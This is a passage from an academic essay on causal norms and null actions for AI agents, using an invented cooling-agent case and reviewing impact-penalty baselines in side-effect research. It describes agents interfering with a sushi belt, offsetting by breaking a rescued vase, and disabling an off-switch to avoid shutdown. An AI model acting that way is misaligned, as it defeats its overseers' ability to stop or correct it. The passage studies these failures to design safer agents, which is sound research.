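All four differences are in the predicted direction, but their sizes fit less well. For a given change in P(C), the formula implies a smaller shift when both factors are needed, because it multiplies the change by 1 − P(A). The ratings instead shifted more in that case, by 2.24 points against 0.93 for rules and by 1.00 against 0.78 for frequencies. This does not refute the theory, because Icard and colleagues predict only directions, and ratings on a seven-point scale need not rise in proportion to causal strength. But some other process could be adding to the effect, particularly when someone has broken a rule.

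The reversal would mean that breaking a rule could lower an AI agent's measured impact, if impact were measured by asking people what the agent caused. Suppose an agent deletes a file at the same moment as a scheduled cleanup that would have deleted it anyway. If people judge this case as they judged Billy's, they will call the agent less of a cause when it had no permission to delete the file than when it had permission.

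Norms also affect judgments about agents who remove a safeguard. In the example from *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, Mike knocks over a bottle, and Peter stops Jack from catching it. The spill depends on Peter as much as on Mike, but most people would call Mike the greater cause. Simple counterfactual dependence cannot explain the difference. A model in which people imagine normal alternatives more often than abnormal ones might explain it, and it implies that changing what is normal for Peter or Jack could change people's judgment.

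### Blame, conversation and the meaning of "cause"

The model of Icard and colleagues has several rivals. The psychologist Mark Alicke proposes that people form a negative view of someone and then favor causal claims that would justify blaming that person. This is a more specific version of the bias that Blanchard and Schaffer suspect. It fits the pen story, but the patient's recovery and the red wire are harder to explain this way. The motion detector that responds to one person is harder still, because a wish to blame Billy should not make him seem less of a cause when he breaks the rule.

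Knobe adds evidence from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region important for emotional responses. The patients read about a company chairman who starts a profitable program and says that he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally if the program harms it, but that he helped it unintentionally if the program helps. The patients showed the same pattern, and all of them called the harm intentional. The effect therefore doesn't seem to require a strong emotional reaction. But this evidence is weaker than the story of the wires, because it concerns intention rather than causation, and because people might be motivated to blame someone without feeling much emotion.

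Alicke's account may still be partly right. When both factors were needed, breaking a rule raised Billy's rating less in the one story with a good outcome than in the others. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with something good. They do not claim that a single process explains every judgment.

The effect may instead come from what a causal claim implies in conversation. Julia Driver suggests that it may be true that the assistant caused the problem but misleading to say so, because asking who caused a "problem" sounds like asking who is to blame. This explanation is plausible for the pens but weaker for the wires, which nobody could blame, and Icard and colleagues argue that it does not predict the reversal.

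The word "cause" might also have two meanings, one of which is "is morally responsible for". *Causation and norms of proper functioning* reports two findings that others have used to support this view, namely that moral violations affect judgments about agents but not about inanimate objects, and that the effect varies with what the agents know. In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, Kirfel and Lagnado write that researchers often neglect agents' knowledge, and they control for it in their tests of statistical norms.

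*Causation and norms of proper functioning* nevertheless defends the importance of imagined alternatives. Its experiments made some alternatives more relevant without using moral content, and causal judgments changed just as they did after moral and functional violations. If "cause" were ambiguous and sometimes meant moral responsibility, that would not obviously predict this result, and it would be hard to describe a misplaced wire as morally responsible for anything.

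The dispute also matters to philosophers who want their theories to agree with ordinary judgments. *Following the FAD* presents variations on a simple scenario in which people's answers differ from the verdicts of Halpern and Pearl's theory, Hitchcock's, and Halpern and Hitchcock's. The last two use defaults or normality and still don't match people's answers. The proposed repair draws on the view that ordinary causal claims are partly about responsibility. If that view is right, we can learn less about causation from these experiments than Hitchcock and Knobe suppose. The experiments would still give a designer reason to doubt that ordinary language contains a norm-free idea of inaction, because judgments of responsibility also depend on norms.

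### When the wording chooses the baseline

Wording, as well as norms, can influence what people compare things with. Colombo discusses Kahneman and Tversky's experiment about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with no one saved otherwise, and 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group saw the same two programs described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the certain option, and 78 percent preferred the gamble.

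Kahneman and Tversky attribute the change to a shift in people's reference point. People compare the outcomes with everyone dying when the programs are described in terms of lives saved, and with everyone living when they are described in terms of deaths. The philosopher Tamara Horowitz connects this with doing and allowing. The certain program seems to do good while allowing some harm under the first wording, but seems to do harm under the second. The wording was enough to shift the reference point, even though nobody had broken a rule or neglected a duty in either version.

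We can't learn from the percentages whether a health official should compare the programs with everyone dying or with everyone living. The experiments on norms leave the same kind of question open. Cushman and colleagues found that opponents of abortion rights were more likely than supporters to see seeking an abortion as a cause of what happened next. Both groups could accept the same causal model, and the average of their answers would mostly reflect how many people from each side took part.

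A designer could still ask users which of an agent's options they would call doing nothing, and their answers might show which behavior would surprise them. But the null action they pick would probably depend on her own norms, because users usually learn what a system is for from the people who build and deploy it. The respondents likewise learned from the story that the red wire did not belong on the battery.

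## Testing each kind of default on an AI agent's options

A designer who doesn't want to adopt her users' idea of doing nothing can apply each kind of default to the system itself. The following case and its numbers are invented. An AI agent has four options, each of which somebody could call doing nothing.

A language-model agent controls the cooling fans in a data center. Every five minutes it receives a temperature reading. It can then send a tool call, a structured message that another program carries out, to set the fans to any whole percentage of full speed. The fan controller keeps the last speed it received. The agent can also hand control to the operator on duty. A separate program, the watchdog, checks that the agent's process is running and turns the fans to full speed if it has stopped.

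The agent usually follows a simple rule, with the speed in percent and the temperature in degrees Celsius:

fan speed = 40 + 5 × (temperature − 24)

Air enters at 18°C and warms up as it passes the servers. It warms less when the fans run faster:

settled temperature = 18 + heat ÷ fan speed

On a quiet evening the heat, in arbitrary units, is 240. The fans run at 40 percent and the temperature stays at 24°C. Then someone starts a large job, the heat rises to 840, and the temperature reading reaches 30°C. The servers will shut down at 35°C, and changing the fan speed after the next reading would be too late to prevent that.

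| Option | Fan speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send no call | 40% | Heading for 39°C, so the servers shut down |
| Hand over to the operator | 40% until she acts | Depends on her |
| Stop the process | 100% | Settles at 26.4°C |
| Send the usual control call | 70% | Settles at 30°C |

If the agent sends no call, it gives no instructions. Handing over leaves the decision to a person. Stopping the process leaves no agent to act, and sending the usual call continues what the agent has done all month.

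### What each criterion selects

Each entry in the next table describes the situation in a way that leads the criterion to select that option. A dash means that no natural description of this case does so.

| Criterion | No call | Hand over | Stop | Usual call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed behavior | The system is the fan controller | – | The system is everything except the agent | The system includes the running agent |
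| Bodily stillness | No tool calls | – | No computation | – |
| Inert state | Any speed persists | – | Only full speed persists | Only 70% persists |
| Frequency | Count by reading | Count only extreme heat | – | Count by hour |
| Proper function | – | The heat exceeds the agent's approved range | The agent is unreliable | The agent is working normally |
| Duty | A technician is working on the fans | The law requires human approval | Someone must keep the servers running | Someone must keep the servers running |

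Which option counts as undisturbed behavior depends on what the system includes. If the system is only the fan controller, it keeps the fans at 40 percent when left alone, which favors sending no call. If the system is the whole installation apart from the agent, leaving it alone means removing the agent, and the watchdog then turns the fans to full speed. If the system includes the running agent, it is undisturbed as long as nobody interrupts the agent, which will then send the usual call.

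The default also depends on which variable the designer treats as inertial, Hitchcock's term for variables that keep their earlier value by default. If she treats the fan speed as inertial, the default speed is 40 percent. If she instead treats the rule linking speed to temperature as inertial, it is 70 percent. Newton's laws determine that a drifting ball keeps its velocity and not its position, but no comparable law determines what stays the same by default in a fan and the software that runs it.

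Hitchcock's rule of thumb about human action treats keeping still as the default, and it needs a counterpart for an agent without a body. If keeping still means sending no tool calls, an agent that writes several pages of reasoning but sends none counts as keeping still. If it means doing no computation, the agent keeps still only when its process is stopped, and it would have to issue a command to stop it.

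This verdict also depends on the time step. When each step is a five-minute reading, silence is the absence of a call. But a language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and finishes by producing a special token that marks the end, so when each step is a single token, ending the output is a selection like any other.

Hall's test for an inert state asks whether the state persists when every part of the system is in it. While the agent sends no calls, any fan speed persists, so the test favors none of them. With the process stopped, only full speed persists. Under the usual rule, a speed s persists if the temperature it produces leads the agent to set s again:

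s = 40 + 5 × (18 + 840 ÷ s − 24)

The only positive solution is 70. So we get a unique inert speed only after deciding whether the dynamics include a stopped agent or a working one, which is close to what we were using the test to decide. The fans also have their own resting state, since they stop turning without power, but none of the four options produces it. The agent would have to send a call switching the fans off, which nobody would describe as doing nothing.

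Testing statistical frequency requires a log of the agent's choices. Suppose that over 30 days the agent sent no call at 7,800 of its 8,640 readings, because the fans were already at the right speed. It sent a control call at 800, handed over at 38 and stopped at 2. If we count by reading, sending no call is by far the most frequent option. But 600 of the month's 720 hours contain at least one control call, so a designer who counts by the hour will find that calls are normal.

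Changing the reference class, the set of cases we count, can change the verdict again. Few of those 8,640 readings resemble the one at 30°C. When the temperature had risen by several degrees, the agent nearly always sent a call. If we count only the occasions when the heat had more than tripled, there may have been just three, and the agent may have handed over each time. This narrowest class is the most like the present case, but three occasions are weak evidence of what is usual.

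Training makes frequency an odd standard for an AI agent. If developers reward an agent for handing over in unfamiliar conditions, that can become its most frequent response there, so the log partly reflects what they rewarded. If, during training, they also penalized the agent for departing from its most frequent behavior, the baseline would move as the agent learned.

Proper function depends on which part of the system we ask about. The agent's function is to keep the servers cool, so it works properly when it sends the usual call. The engineers installed the watchdog for times when the agent is unreliable, and stopping the process puts it to use. If they approved the agent only for heat below 500, it should hand over. Identifying the agent's function by the behavior its training favored would still depend on the developers' choices, because they decided what to reward.

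Duties can come from sources other than the designer. A statute might require a person to approve changes in an emergency, which favors handing over to a person. If a hospital keeps patient records on the servers, somebody presumably has a duty to keep them running, and either the usual call or stopping the process would fulfill it. If a technician has her hands in the fans, the agent should leave the fan speed alone. A legal duty can therefore meet the condition that excludes the designer's norms. But the default it gives is what the agent ought to do, which in an emergency may be very different from doing nothing.

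### Counting the ways an agent could have acted

In *Negation and Abstention*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett counts alternatives instead of looking for a favored one. He compares two stories about a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In the first, a man pushes the vehicle and it rolls over the edge. In the second, the vehicle is already rolling, and the man could stop it with a rock but doesn't. Most people would say he made the first vehicle crash and allowed the second one to crash.

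To explain the difference, Bennett looks for the weakest fact about the man's conduct that guarantees the crash, given the facts about his surroundings. In the first story, that fact is that he pushed the vehicle, and in the second, it is that he didn't put the rock in its way. Bennett calls a fact about someone's conduct negative if nearly all the ways the person could have moved would have made it true, and positive if hardly any would. Very few movements would have pushed the vehicle, while almost any movement would have left the rock where it was. The man's conduct is therefore positively relevant to the first crash and negatively relevant to the second.

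This account doesn't appeal to norms. In *Positive and Negative Relevance* (1983), Bennett leaves both duty and knowledge out of it. If someone could have closed the gate at a railway crossing and didn't, her conduct is negatively relevant to the gate's being open, even if closing it wasn't her job and she didn't know that she could. Bennett's reason for leaving them out is that we can then compare how well ignorance excuses people who opened a gate with how well it excuses people who failed to close one.

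The account also avoids the relabeling problem that affected tests based only on equations. Bennett imagines that English had a verb "to ose", meaning not to close. We could then say that the keeper osed the gate, and we would need the word "not" only to describe closing it. But the new verb doesn't change how many movements would have closed the gate. Without appealing to norms, a measure of this kind could in principle distinguish an assassin who keeps his poison in his pocket from one who uses it.

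Bennett points out that his distinction doesn't single out any particular way of behaving, so it can't supply a null action by itself. A designer could still use it to determine whether her agent made the servers shut down or merely allowed it, if she can replace ways of moving with something suitable for software.

We could count output texts. If outputs can be up to 20 tokens long and there are 100,000 different tokens, the agent has about 10¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Even if a trillion of them were calls that kept the servers running, that would be only about one in 10⁸⁸. If the software ignores gibberish, almost every output leads to a shutdown.

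Another possibility is to count the actions the interface offers. The servers stay up at any speed of 50 percent or more, which covers 51 of the 101 speeds the agent can set. They also stay up if the agent stops the process, or if it hands over and the operator is quick. So if the operator is quick, 53 of the 104 available actions keep the servers running.

A third measure weights each output by how likely the agent is to produce it. Suppose a well-trained agent has a 98 percent chance of sending the usual call at 30°C, and every other output would lead to a shutdown.

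| Measure | Share of the agent's options that ends in a shutdown | Verdict on an agent that sends no call |
|---|---|---|
| Possible texts | Almost all | It allows the shutdown |
| Actions in the interface | 51 of 104 | No verdict |
| Texts weighted by the agent's probabilities | 2% | It makes the shutdown happen |

The first verdict is perhaps the one most people would expect, but it depends on how the software treats gibberish. If an unreadable output crashed the process, the watchdog would turn the fans to full speed and almost every text would save the servers. An agent that sent no call would then count as having made the servers shut down. The third verdict depends on training. The better the training, the more clearly an agent that does nothing counts as making the shutdown happen. Bennett considered measuring human options by their probability or difficulty, but couldn't get either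 to work.

The same difficulty arises when Bennett considers describing actions by their effects. In one of his stories, a man files a lawsuit that costs a poor village a thousand dollars. In a second, he stops his accountant from sending it a thousand dollars, and in a third he doesn't send the money. Only the first two require fairly specific movements, so Bennett classifies them together. If we counted the things the man could do with his money instead of his possible movements, the second would belong with the third. Bennett finds this natural but can't see how to generalize it. A designer faces a similar choice between counting texts and counting fan speeds.

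In *Most Ways I could Move*, Woollard defends Bennett's general approach but argues that his way of measuring human movement fails. Bennett pairs each movement that would stop the vehicle with a similar movement that would just miss, and infers that the missing movements take up far more of the space of possible movements. But there are probably infinitely many possible movements, and pairing infinite sets shows little about their size. For example, we can pair every real number with a number between 0 and 1.

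Woollard's replacement represents a movement by the changing length of every muscle the person controls. The distance between two movements depends on the squared differences in muscle length, added up over all the muscles and the whole duration. She covers each set of movements with balls of a fixed radius, where a ball contains every movement within that distance of its center. One set is larger than another if covering it takes more balls at every sufficiently small radius.

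A language model with a maximum output length has only finitely many possible outputs, so a designer can count them and the problem about infinity doesn't arise. The other half of Woollard's proposal is harder to apply, because engineers determine what an agent can output and can change it in an afternoon, whereas anatomy determines which muscles a person has. If the engineers allow the agent to produce only valid calls, its options shrink from 10¹⁰⁰ texts to 104 actions.

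Human cases can have the same feature. Woollard mentions a nearly paralyzed man who can only leave his finger where it is, press it down or press it further down, and either press calls a nurse. Two of his three movements call her, so Bennett's account seems to classify calling the nurse as an omission. Woollard suggests avoiding this by being more careful about which movements count as possible. For an agent with a small set of tools, that means deciding whether to count the texts it could write or the calls the software would accept.

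Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, raises a different problem. Moving faster than half one's maximum speed counts as negative because it takes up most of the space of possible movements. In three dimensions, the faster velocities fill seven eighths of the space. Bennett could reply that seven eighths isn't enough because he requires nearly the whole space. But the share grows with the number of independent directions of movement, and with ten it is above 99.9 percent.

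The same is true of texts. If we count outputs of up to 20 tokens, more than 99.99 percent have the full length, and exactly one is empty. Producing a long text is therefore a negative fact about the agent, and producing nothing is about as positive as a fact can be. Bennett accepts a similar result for people. He imagines Henry in a sealed room full of metallic dust, where an electric circuit will close only if Henry keeps perfectly still. On Bennett's account, Henry makes the circuit close by keeping still. Most people disagree, but Bennett suspects they are generalizing from ordinary cases, in which keeping still has the same result as almost anything else. If he is right, we have no special reason to treat an empty output as the null action.

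Bennett also develops an account from the work of Alan Donagan, and this one does identify a single point of comparison, which is what would have happened if the person had not exercised her agency at all. Someone allows an outcome if she could have prevented it and it would have happened without any exercise of her agency. The two accounts usually agree, but they disagree about a man who could suppress a muscle spasm that is about to push the vehicle, but lets it happen. He allows the crash on Donagan's account and makes it happen on Bennett's. Bennett thinks that people confidently call something "allowing" only when it counts as allowing on both accounts.

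Donagan's question is close to what a designer wants to ask, but harder to answer for software. Bennett describes a person who abstains as leaving the world to run as it would if she were asleep or on autopilot. For the cooling agent, being asleep differs from being on autopilot, since on autopilot it sends the usual call. Removing the agent doesn't settle the question either. Bennett notes that a person's absence can change how others behave, as when a fool sets the vehicle rolling only because he sees someone standing there. The watchdog also reacts to the agent's absence. We could keep the process running and suppress its decisions, but then we would have to say what the process does without them.

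Bennett doesn't think his own distinction has any basic moral significance, because whether someone acted badly can't depend simply on how many other movements would have had the same result. Counting movements keeps his measure free of norms, but it also gives a designer little reason to care how the measure classifies her agent's conduct.

### The smuggling argument

Undisturbed behavior, stillness, inertness, frequency and Bennett's count are all descriptive, since none of them asks what should happen. The cooling case nevertheless suggests that they let the designer's norms in unnoticed. We can state this smuggling argument as follows:

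1. A descriptive criterion selects exactly one of the agent's options only after people have made modeling choices, such as a boundary, a time step, a reference class or a measure, and engineering choices about how the parts behave.
2. These choices express the designer's purposes.
3. A criterion relies on the designer's norms if it selects an option only after choices that express her purposes.
4. Therefore, a descriptive criterion selects exactly one option only by relying on the designer's norms.

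An obvious reply is that we can check a fact created by design without sharing the designers' purposes, or even knowing them. An auditor who thinks that full speed wastes electricity can still stop the process and watch the fans speed up. Similarly, we can measure a bridge's weight limit without endorsing the purposes behind it. The third premise is therefore false as it stands, at least for engineering choices.

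To repair the argument, we need to separate norms that explain why a default exists from norms that justify using it. The engineers may have set the watchdog to full speed because a damaged server costs more than the electricity. That explains why the fans speed up when the process stops, but it doesn't justify comparing the agent's conduct with full speed. We would have a good reason to make this comparison if we wanted to know what the company gains by running the agent at all, but the previous setting would be a better baseline for finding out what the agent changed in the last five minutes.

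Engineers chose full speed as the safe fallback to protect servers, not to measure electricity use, so their care in choosing it doesn't make it the right baseline for that. Confusing the two purposes can make a poor comparison look sound. The usual call slows the fans by 30 percentage points compared with full speed, but speeds them up by 30 compared with sending no call.

The reply works less well for modeling choices. The controller holds its last speed, the watchdog turns the fans up, and the running agent would send its usual call. These claims are compatible and equally factual. To select one option, someone has to decide which fact matters for the comparison, and she needs a purpose to do that.

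But the purpose doesn't have to be the designer's. A regulator could draw the boundary for her own reasons and require every company to use it. That would satisfy the condition excluding the designer's norms, although it would replace them with the regulator's. The smuggling argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that, in a case like this one, a descriptive criterion can select a single option only by relying on somebody's purposes.

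There may be systems in which every reasonable description of doing nothing fits the same option. The engineers could bring the cooling case closer to this by setting the watchdog to hold the last fan speed. Stopping the process would then have the same effect on the fans as sending no call. But this change would remove a safeguard, and the servers would shut down either way. Making the null action easier to identify doesn't necessarily make it a better basis for comparison.

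Another reply is that people can argue rationally about defaults. According to *Graded Causation and Defaults*, once we know what a causal model is for, some assignments of defaults are more natural or better motivated than others. Some criticisms are purely factual. For example, a designer might wrongly claim that the temperature would stay at 24°C if the agent sent no call. Other criticisms concern relevance, and would apply if she took her frequencies from a month when the temperature sensor was broken.

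This is a good answer to anyone who thinks defaults are arbitrary, but it doesn't defeat the smuggling argument, because many of the best criticisms of a default appeal to what the comparison is for. We would object to using the month with the broken sensor if we wanted to know how a working agent behaves, but an investigator studying that month's failures might need those frequencies. Once the factual mistakes are corrected, the remaining disagreement is likely to be about what the comparison is for.

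### Refusal as a designated default

A designer can also designate a null action instead of searching for one, as Anthropic does with refusal in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. Anthropic needs the designation only to show that Claude can always obey the hard constraints, so it doesn't matter here that "refusal" covers both silence and an explanation.

The guarantee would fail if the constraints also set goals for Claude to promote. Claude must never help with a bioweapons attack, for example, but the constraints don't require it to prevent one. If they did, refusing might itself break a constraint. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to prevent someone else from carrying out a much more dangerous attack. It accepts this unattractive consequence for the sake of predictability.

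The constitution also uses the word "default", but for what Claude does without specific instructions, such as replying in the user's language. Anthropic says that these behaviors should be the best ones in the context, given no other information, and it lets users and the businesses that deploy Claude adjust many of them. In the cooling case, a default behavior would be much like the usual control call, while refusal would be more like sending no call or handing over with an explanation. Anthropic can keep default behaviors and refusal separate because it doesn't use either to measure Claude's effects.

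The idea of refusal fits an agent like the one in the data center less well than it fits a chatbot, because the cooling agent receives only temperature readings, not requests it could refuse. The agent also set the fans to 40 percent itself earlier in the evening. If it now sends no call, we could describe it as remaining passive or as still running the fans at a speed that has become too low. Anthropic's designation doesn't settle which description is right. It probably doesn't need to, because the hard constraints are meant for flagrant cases, and the constitution leaves unclear ones to Claude's broader judgment.

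## Impact baselines as choices of default

After choosing a null action, a designer still has to decide when the comparison with it begins. Suppose the null action for the cooling agent is to send no call. If the agent sends no call at the next reading, the fans stay at 40 percent, where it set them earlier in the evening. But if it had sent no calls since its installation, the fans might still be at 60 percent, the speed an engineer last set by hand. Turning them up to 70 percent is a change of 30 points from the first baseline and 10 from the second.

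Researchers who design impact penalties have proposed several baselines for this comparison, and these lead to quite different behavior even when the no-op stays the same.

### The penalty

Krakovna and colleagues give the agent this reward at each time step t:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

- sₜ is the state of the environment at step t, and aₜ is the action that the agent takes in it.
- r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for the task.
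- sₜ₊₁ is the state that results from the action.
- s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state for the same moment.
- d is the deviation measure, a number for how far the resulting state departs from the baseline state.
- β is a positive number that sets how much a given deviation costs.

The weight β is meant to allow intended effects. An agent that has to make an omelette will still break eggs if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking them. An agent crossing a room will walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a few steps.

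The simplest deviation measure, unreachability, depends on how hard it is to get from the agent's state to the baseline state. It equals 1 − γⁿ if getting there takes n steps, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and it equals 1 if the baseline state can't be reached. Relative reachability instead measures how much harder each state of the environment is to reach from the agent's state than from the baseline, averaged over all states. Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and distance doesn't matter (γ = 1). An action that puts four of them permanently out of reach has a relative reachability penalty of 0.4. If the baseline state is one of the four, the action's unreachability penalty is 1, and it would still be 1 if the action had put nine states out of reach.

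A third measure, attainable utility, replaces the ability to reach states with the ability to earn reward under a variety of reward functions.

### Four baselines

Write I(s) for the state that follows s after one no-op. The four main baselines are then:

| Baseline | Comparison state | Matching idea of default |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s′ₜ = s₀ | Nothing changes after the start |
| Inaction | s′ₜ = I applied t times to s₀ | The world runs on undisturbed from the start |
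| Stepwise inaction | s′ₜ = I(sₜ₋₁) | An inertial variable, whose default resets at each step |
| Future inaction | s′ₜ₊ₖ = I applied k times to sₜ | The world runs on undisturbed from now |

The last column is an interpretation, and does not come from the papers on impact penalties.

The starting-state baseline treats each variable's initial value as its permanent default. This is reasonable if only the agent causes change. But a drifting ball and a running clock change without being disturbed, and this baseline counts those changes as departures from the default.

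The inaction baseline is closer to Hall's question about what a system would do if nothing acted on it. The system here is everything except the agent, so the baseline includes whatever other people and machines would have done.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which at every step compares acting with not acting. It resembles Hitchcock's treatment of inertial variables. Once an agent has moved a vase to a shelf, being on the shelf becomes the vase's default. But an inertial variable keeps its old value by default, whereas this baseline includes any change that would occur in one step without the agent's action, such as the movement of a vase on a conveyor belt.

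Naiff and Goel describe the future inaction baseline, which compares the future in which the agent takes no further action with the future in which it takes the action under consideration and then does nothing more. When the agent is choosing a single action, this amounts to the stepwise baseline with a look ahead.

Turner and colleagues explain the first three baselines by what each assumes about how the world came to suit people. The first assumes that someone arranged it well at the start, the second that processes already under way keep it in order, and the third that those processes also adjust to what the agent does. On this account, a baseline is chosen both because it describes an undisturbed system and because people's purposes have already shaped that system.

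### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues built small simulated worlds to show how a baseline can go wrong. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, and can do so equally fast with or without knocking the sushi off the belt. Under the starting-state baseline, the dish's disappearance counts as a deviation, so the agent has a reason to knock the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

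In another environment, a belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent receives a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks under the inaction baseline, so an agent that saves it departs from the baseline, and is penalized, at every later step. The agent can avoid further penalties by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

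A version with invented numbers shows both problems. The episode lasts 20 steps, and the reward for taking the vase off is 50. Left alone, the vase breaks at step 4. The agent can take it off at step 1 and, if it likes, put it back at step 2, in which case the vase breaks at step 6. Let the deviation be 1 whenever the vase is intact in one state and broken in the other, and let β be 2. For the stepwise baseline, let the deviation be 1 when an action changes whether the vase will eventually break. The agent's total reward is then:

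| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | −34 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it off and keeps it off | 50 | 16 | 48 |
| Takes it off and puts it back | 20 | 46 | 46 |

With the inaction baseline, the agent loses 2 points at each of 17 steps for keeping the vase safe, so it scores highest by saving the vase and then letting it break. With the stepwise baseline, it loses points once for saving the vase and would lose points again for putting it back.

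In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) say that an agent has an interference incentive if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to zero. The baseline policy here is to take only no-ops. If we remove the 50 points from the table, leaving the vase alone is the best policy under both inaction baselines. Under the starting-state baseline, leaving it alone still brings a penalty of 34 and taking it off brings none, so the agent would rescue a vase that nobody had asked it to touch.

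That is probably a good thing to do with a vase, but the agent would have the same reason to rescue the sushi. The 2020 paper says that the baseline policy represents what happens by default and need not be safe or effective. It serves to filter out changes that the agent did not cause. Marklund and colleagues likewise distinguish such baselines, which measure impact and constrain behavior, from a standard for judging performance.

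### The gridworld experiments

In the original experiments, Krakovna and colleagues compared the starting-state, inaction and stepwise baselines, each with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They also varied whether distance mattered and whether the measure counted only losses or both losses and gains. They trained a tabular Q-learning agent, which keeps a table of estimated long-run rewards for each action in each state, for 10,000 episodes. The agent chose fewer actions at random as training went on, and none in the last 1,000 episodes.

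For relative reachability with discounting, the agents learned the following behavior:

| World | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the sushi off the belt | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Vase | Saves the vase | Saves it, then puts it back | Saves the vase |
| Box | Moves the box safely | Moves the box safely | Moves the box safely |

In the third environment, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner from which nobody can recover it. The unreachability measure failed there with every baseline. Moving the box in any direction makes the baseline state unreachable, so the agent always received the maximum penalty for pushing it. This failure comes from the deviation measure, not the baseline.

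The measure also affected whether a baseline's faults appeared. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline did not lead the agent to interfere with the sushi, but only because the agent could never return to the starting state and so received the maximum penalty whatever it did. Undiscounted relative reachability that counted only losses did not lead to offsetting, because saving the vase made no states unreachable and so incurred no penalty. However, this measure ignores any side effect that the agent could reverse.

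For each penalty and world, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what a no-op would do. The successes therefore show what a penalty can achieve when someone who already knows the right behavior tunes it. The failures are stronger evidence, since none of the eight values removed them.

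Turner and colleagues found a similar pattern with attainable utility, using 30 randomly generated reward functions and agents that planned nine steps ahead. The agent blocked a pallet moving towards a person when given the starting-state baseline, and put the vase back when given the inaction baseline. With the stepwise baseline, it passed all five tests.

These results date from 2018 and 2019 and come from tiny worlds. Calculating relative reachability exactly requires considering every pair of states, which is infeasible for anything much larger. The results still isolate the effect of the baseline, and for a while they made the stepwise baseline look like the best choice.

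### Effects that arrive later

A comparison that restarts at every step can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The designer simulates a run of further no-ops from both the agent's state and the baseline state, then compares the two futures. The vase breaks in only one of them, so the agent is penalized at the moment it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, while Krakovna and colleagues sum the comparisons over all later steps, with less weight on more distant ones.

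Rollouts can make a very large difference. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and an auxiliary reward function gives it a point for every step that it stays on. A one-step comparison gives disabling the switch a penalty of only 1, because an agent that did nothing now could still disable it at the next step. The baseline has to continue the inaction until the agent is shut down, and the penalty is then 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

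*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* uses the example of a jumping agent to show an oddity of no-op rollouts. The agent may have a good plan for landing, but the rollout assumes that it will do nothing once it is in the air. The paper suggests using the agent's own policy for that part of the simulation instead.

More seriously, rollouts do not give the agent a reason to clean up after itself. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that must open the front door to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, wind will knock over and break a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. The vase breaking is then the default outcome, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

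*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a harsher example. An agent accelerates along a straight road toward a red light and a pedestrian, and the car then keeps moving by default. The agent was already penalized for the collision when it accelerated, so hitting the pedestrian adds no penalty, and stopping might even incur one. Gallow similarly noted that Victim's death may be the inertial outcome once we take the poison for granted. Treating the death as the default is harmless when describing Victim's prospects, but bad in an incentive for whoever supplied the poison.

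Running the no-ops from the start avoids this problem. In that baseline, the door never opens and the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. The 2020 paper therefore recommends the older inaction baseline, even though it can lead the agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

### When undoing an effect is right

The rescued vase and the open door have the same structure. Let F be 1 if the agent takes the first action, which is either taking the vase off the belt or opening the door. Let U be 1 if it then undoes that action, and let C be 1 if the vase's fate differs from what it would have been without the agent. In both cases:

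C = F and not U

A penalty that depends only on C must treat the two cases alike. This is the isomorphism problem again, with good and bad offsetting in place of the match and the needless antidote. A measure that counts only losses can separate the two kinds of offsetting, because breaking a vase, unlike saving one, removes options. But it separates them by the direction of the change, which won't always match the task's purpose.

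According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers*, undoing an effect is desirable when the effect was only a means to completing the task, like the open door, and undesirable when it is a consequence of completing the task, like the vase's survival. If the task has a distinct goal state, a causal graph could show which variables lie downstream of it, and a baseline could discourage the agent from undoing those while leaving it free to undo the rest. The equations can identify these variables once someone has specified the goal, but that specification depends on the designer's purposes. The paper leaves open how to extend the idea to tasks in which reward accumulates gradually.

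The 2020 paper proposes the simpler fix of continuing to reward the agent for as long as the task remains done. An agent that gets a point at every step while the vase is intact has no reason to break it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* objects that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh real side effects. The agent would also have a new reason to resist being shut down, because it would still be collecting reward. And again, some tasks have no finished state.

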